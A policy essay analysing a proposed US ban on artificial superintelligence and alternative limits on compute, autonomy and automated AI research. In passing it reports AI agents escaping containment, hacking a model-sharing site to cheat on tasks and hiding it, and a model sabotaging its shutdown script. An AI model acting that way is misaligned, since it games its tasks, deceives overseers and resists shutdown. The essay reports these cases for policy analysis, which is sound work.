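Unlike India, the United States can afford to develop frontier AI, but Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban part of that work. They unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Casar said it would not pause all AI and hoped for "medical breakthroughs" from the technology, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). If the bill worked that way, Americans could benefit from AI applications without racing to build superintelligence.

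### What the bill forbids

The bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar wrote before the full text came out, defines superintelligence in two ways. An AI system counts if its abilities "match or exceed" those of people across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. It also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the American government.

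The word "match" makes a big difference. When the bill came out, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Roll Call and Cappelletti, 2026) described the bill's target as AI that exceeds human cognition. Such a ban could leave Legg's minimal AGI lawful, whereas a ban on AI that matches people would forbid it. The wider ban would also require officials to decide when a system matches people, and Jensen Huang already says that Astra does.

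The bill also forbids any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six such traits and that any one is enough for a system to be banned. They include the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate the process of" AI research and development, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call adds the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands, since Common Dreams reports that the bill would prohibit programs that can do this.

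The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of these traits, even inside their own company. A hospital that had downloaded an open-weight model with one of these traits would apparently break the law by keeping it.

The bill would pause other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. Cappelletti reports prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations, and Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover recklessness as well as intent.

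Much ordinary AI would stay legal. A program that looks for tumours in X-rays or plans delivery routes has none of the six traits. A program that searches for new medicines is a harder case, because the chemistry it uses to rule out poisons could also help someone find them. Some of the medical breakthroughs Casar hopes for may therefore depend on how much help with weapons the department allows.

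The bill has not become law. Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections may improve its chances, but bills expire when a new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to introduce it again. President Trump could then veto it. In the week the bill came out, he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", which is closer to an AGI-first strategy than anything in the Action Plan. In early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech that again urged a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (December 2026). Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that a British bill has the same aim.

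### Why ban the precursors?

A ban that covered only finished superintelligence might come too late, because a system that could overthrow a government could presumably also resist that government's inspectors. The sponsors therefore target abilities that would probably come earlier, most importantly automated AI research. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* points out that only thousands of people now do frontier AI research, and that copies of an AI able to do their work could add the equivalent of millions more researchers.

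The sponsors also had a recent example of people losing control of AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. The agents hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide the cheating.

*Reason* objects that the bill would ban systems for what they could do, even if they have caused no harm. But governments already restrict home-made explosives before anyone sets them off. The comparison is fair only if the six traits identify dangerous AI about as reliably as a laboratory test identifies an explosive.

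In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, proposes a more selective approach. Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and high intelligence in one system. A program that predicts protein shapes is highly intelligent, but it performs one task and runs only when instructed. A self-driving taxi is autonomous but only drives. A chatbot may have extensive knowledge of many subjects but act only when prompted. Aguirre would let developers build such tools, under rules that grow stricter as the properties combine, but would bar them from building powerful systems with all three.

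This has an advantage over the bill, which forbids a system for having a single trait, but its weakness is that autonomy is easy to add. A programmer can turn a chatbot into an agent by writing a short program that carries out the chatbot's suggestions and reports the results back to it. The sponsors' phrase about systems that someone could "easily" modify seems meant to address this problem, but it might then cover nearly every capable chatbot.

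### One coding agent, trait by trait

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is a good test because thousands of ordinary businesses could use it and none of them needs to want AGI.

Codex probably fails the bill's test on AI research. GovAI notes that in September 2026 OpenAI reported its systems were routinely completing research tasks that would take its staff days. Those systems may be better than the ones customers get, and OpenAI could argue that automating some tasks doesn't automate "the process". But the bill also covers AI that greatly accelerates research, and Reason quotes the sponsors' claim that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". A judge might well use that claim to interpret "automate".

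Codex very likely fails the bill's hacking criterion too. An agent that can find and fix a security hole usually knows enough to exploit one, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that OpenAI's agents could exploit holes without being asked. Banning agents with this skill would be a serious loss for legitimate users, such as a bank that has to replace weak cryptography in thousands of old programs.

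How the bill applies to help with weapons is less clear. People don't buy Codex to learn about nerve agents, but it runs on a general language model. Since 2025, OpenAI has taken the precaution of treating its strongest models as possibly able to help novices make biological weapons, and has trained them to refuse such requests. The bill concerns capacity, which a model may have even if it refuses to help. OpenAI could reply that a system doesn't display an ability its safeguards block, at least until somebody gets past them.

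Codex has the capacity to deceive humans, as does any program that can write a plausible false sentence, including a customer-service chatbot from 2023. A poker program that bluffs has it too. Taken literally, a ban on systems with this capacity would outlaw far more than frontier AI. A narrower clause might cover only systems that repeatedly mislead the people supervising them in tests.

Whether Codex can modify its own functions depends on what counts as Codex. It can edit the instructions file it reads at the start of a job, and it can rewrite its command-line program, which is open source. But a customer can't let it change the parameters of OpenAI's model. If the bill refers only to the parameters, it wouldn't ban the commercial product on this ground.

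To shut down an agent, a user can close the program or OpenAI can cut off the account. But an agent with permission to run commands can start a task that continues after the program closes. In 2025 Palisade Research told a small model built for Codex to allow itself to be shut down, and the model sabotaged the shutdown script in 12 of 100 runs. Newer models may behave better, but they would still be able to interfere with shutdown.

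Reason is therefore right that the bill would outlaw AI already on sale. One trait is enough for a system to be banned, and Codex has one on any ordinary reading of the bill and probably two more. The sponsors may not consider this a mistake, given what they say about today's models, but it is hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance about AI in general.

Before the bill's full text appeared, Daniel Castro, president of the technology think tank ITIF, objected more broadly that banning advances in AI would sacrifice lower costs for families, medical discoveries and productivity (ITIF, 2026). The pause alone might do less harm than Castro suggests. Firms could keep gaining for years by reorganising around today's models, as factories did around electric motors. The ban on precursors would do more damage to an applications-first strategy, because it would remove many of those models.

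### Limits on training compute

A limit on training compute would be much easier to apply than a list of traits, since a regulator can count chips and hours. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to CongressDocket. The bill would have the government test such systems and propose ways to oversee them, possibly including nationalisation, according to the text on congress.wiki. A stricter law could forbid training above the same threshold.

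An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would reach the threshold in about 29 days. Astra's training used 100,000 Nvidia chips, probably newer and faster ones, so it very likely exceeded the threshold. A cap at this level would deprive the country of the most capable new coding agents and research assistants, though existing ones could stay on sale if the cap applied only to future training. Most specialised tools, such as a model that reads scans, need far less compute and would fall under the cap.

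A fixed cap also loses its effect as methods improve. If developers halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would fit within the cap of 10<sup>26</sup> in three years. LawAI, which advises on AI law, recommends compute thresholds as a first filter and capability tests as a complement. Aguirre's proposed cap is ten times higher, at 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and comes with other rules.

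In March 2026 Senator Sanders introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards on AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). This would be a much cruder way to limit compute, because it would hold back applications along with AGI.

Rival countries could verify a cap on compute more reliably than most other commitments, because the largest data centres are hard to hide. Roll Call reports that Representative Ro Khanna wants an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Without such an agreement, a cap would hold American developers at a level that Chinese developers, who are about three months behind, might soon pass. A shortage of chips would delay the Chinese developers, but probably not permanently.

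### Limits on autonomy

A law could let people use very capable AI as long as someone approves what it does. The time this takes depends on how often the person has to step in. If a coding agent takes 200 steps to finish a job and a programmer spends a minute checking each one, the checking takes three hours and 20 minutes. If the programmer only has to approve the five steps that would be hard to undo, such as deleting customers' records, the checking takes five minutes.

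The stricter rule would end most unattended work, such as overnight software repair by agents. It would also stop self-driving taxis unless the law exempted systems that do only one thing, as Aguirre's approach would. The milder rule would preserve nearly all of these uses, but it would do little to slow AGI development, because a laboratory could keep training more capable models and have its staff approve a few steps a day.

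A rival that ignored limits on autonomy would gain mainly in applications. China's State Council wants AI agents to be almost everywhere by 2030. A Chinese factory whose agents worked through the night could undercut an American one whose agents had to wait for a supervisor. An agreement on these limits would also be very hard to verify, because the same chips can run a chatbot or an unattended agent.

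### Limits on automated AI research

Casar has since moved towards a narrower bill. On 6 November, the day after METR published its estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, Casar posted "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar called a "skinny bill" on the subject a priority for the next Congress and thought it might win some Republican support. Asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill, which, as Reason observes, mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it.

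Anthropic's safety policy comes closer to a usable definition. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that the policy's threshold has two parts. Overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, or Anthropic must expect it to be. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI doing the research, not from extra chips. Cotra judged that Anthropic had already met this threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, though based on what it expected from future models.

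A law with this threshold would therefore affect at least one company immediately, and it would depend on data that only that company has. A simpler measure is the share of research that AI does with little supervision. GovAI reports that Anthropic's figure rose from 1 percent to 26 percent in five months, but a company facing prison terms would have a strong incentive to lower its figure by defining "supervision" broadly.

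This limit would rule out the fewest applications, because a travel agency's coding agent, for example, doesn't design AI models. Some cases would still be awkward. A hospital programmer who asks Codex to improve the hospital's scan-reading software is, strictly speaking, automating AI development. Safety research is also AI research, so a carelessly written ban would stop laboratories from using agents to look for dangerous behaviour in new models. The limit would also slow the improvement of coding agents.

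Congress could avoid most of the awkward cases by combining the limit with a compute threshold. Only companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to limit how much of their research is done by AI, and safety work would be exempt. The hospital could keep using Codex for its scans, but OpenAI could not use it to design Astra's successor. This rule would separate applications from AGI better than the sponsors' list does, because the hospital and OpenAI would be using the same program for different purposes.

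It is uncertain how much the restriction would achieve. Experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how far AI research can be automated, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*. If automation soon stalls, the law would do little good or harm. If it doesn't, a rival's conduct matters more for this restriction than for any other limit. Suppose American developers returned to their old pace while a Chinese developer three months behind doubled its own. The Chinese developer would catch up in three months. That is probably too pessimistic, since Chinese developers are short of chips and would have less to copy if American models improved more slowly.

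According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if other countries and companies joined it, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic was "absolutely in favor of trying" on similar terms. The superintelligence bill requires the new department to work with the State Department to seek international agreements, but it doesn't make the American ban conditional on them. Casar answers critics in the industry that no other industry gets to set its own limits according to its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for regulating American companies, but it doesn't help Washington find out what a laboratory in Beijing is doing. Inspectors could count the laboratory's chips, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a person or an AI agent had designed the experiments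 running on them.
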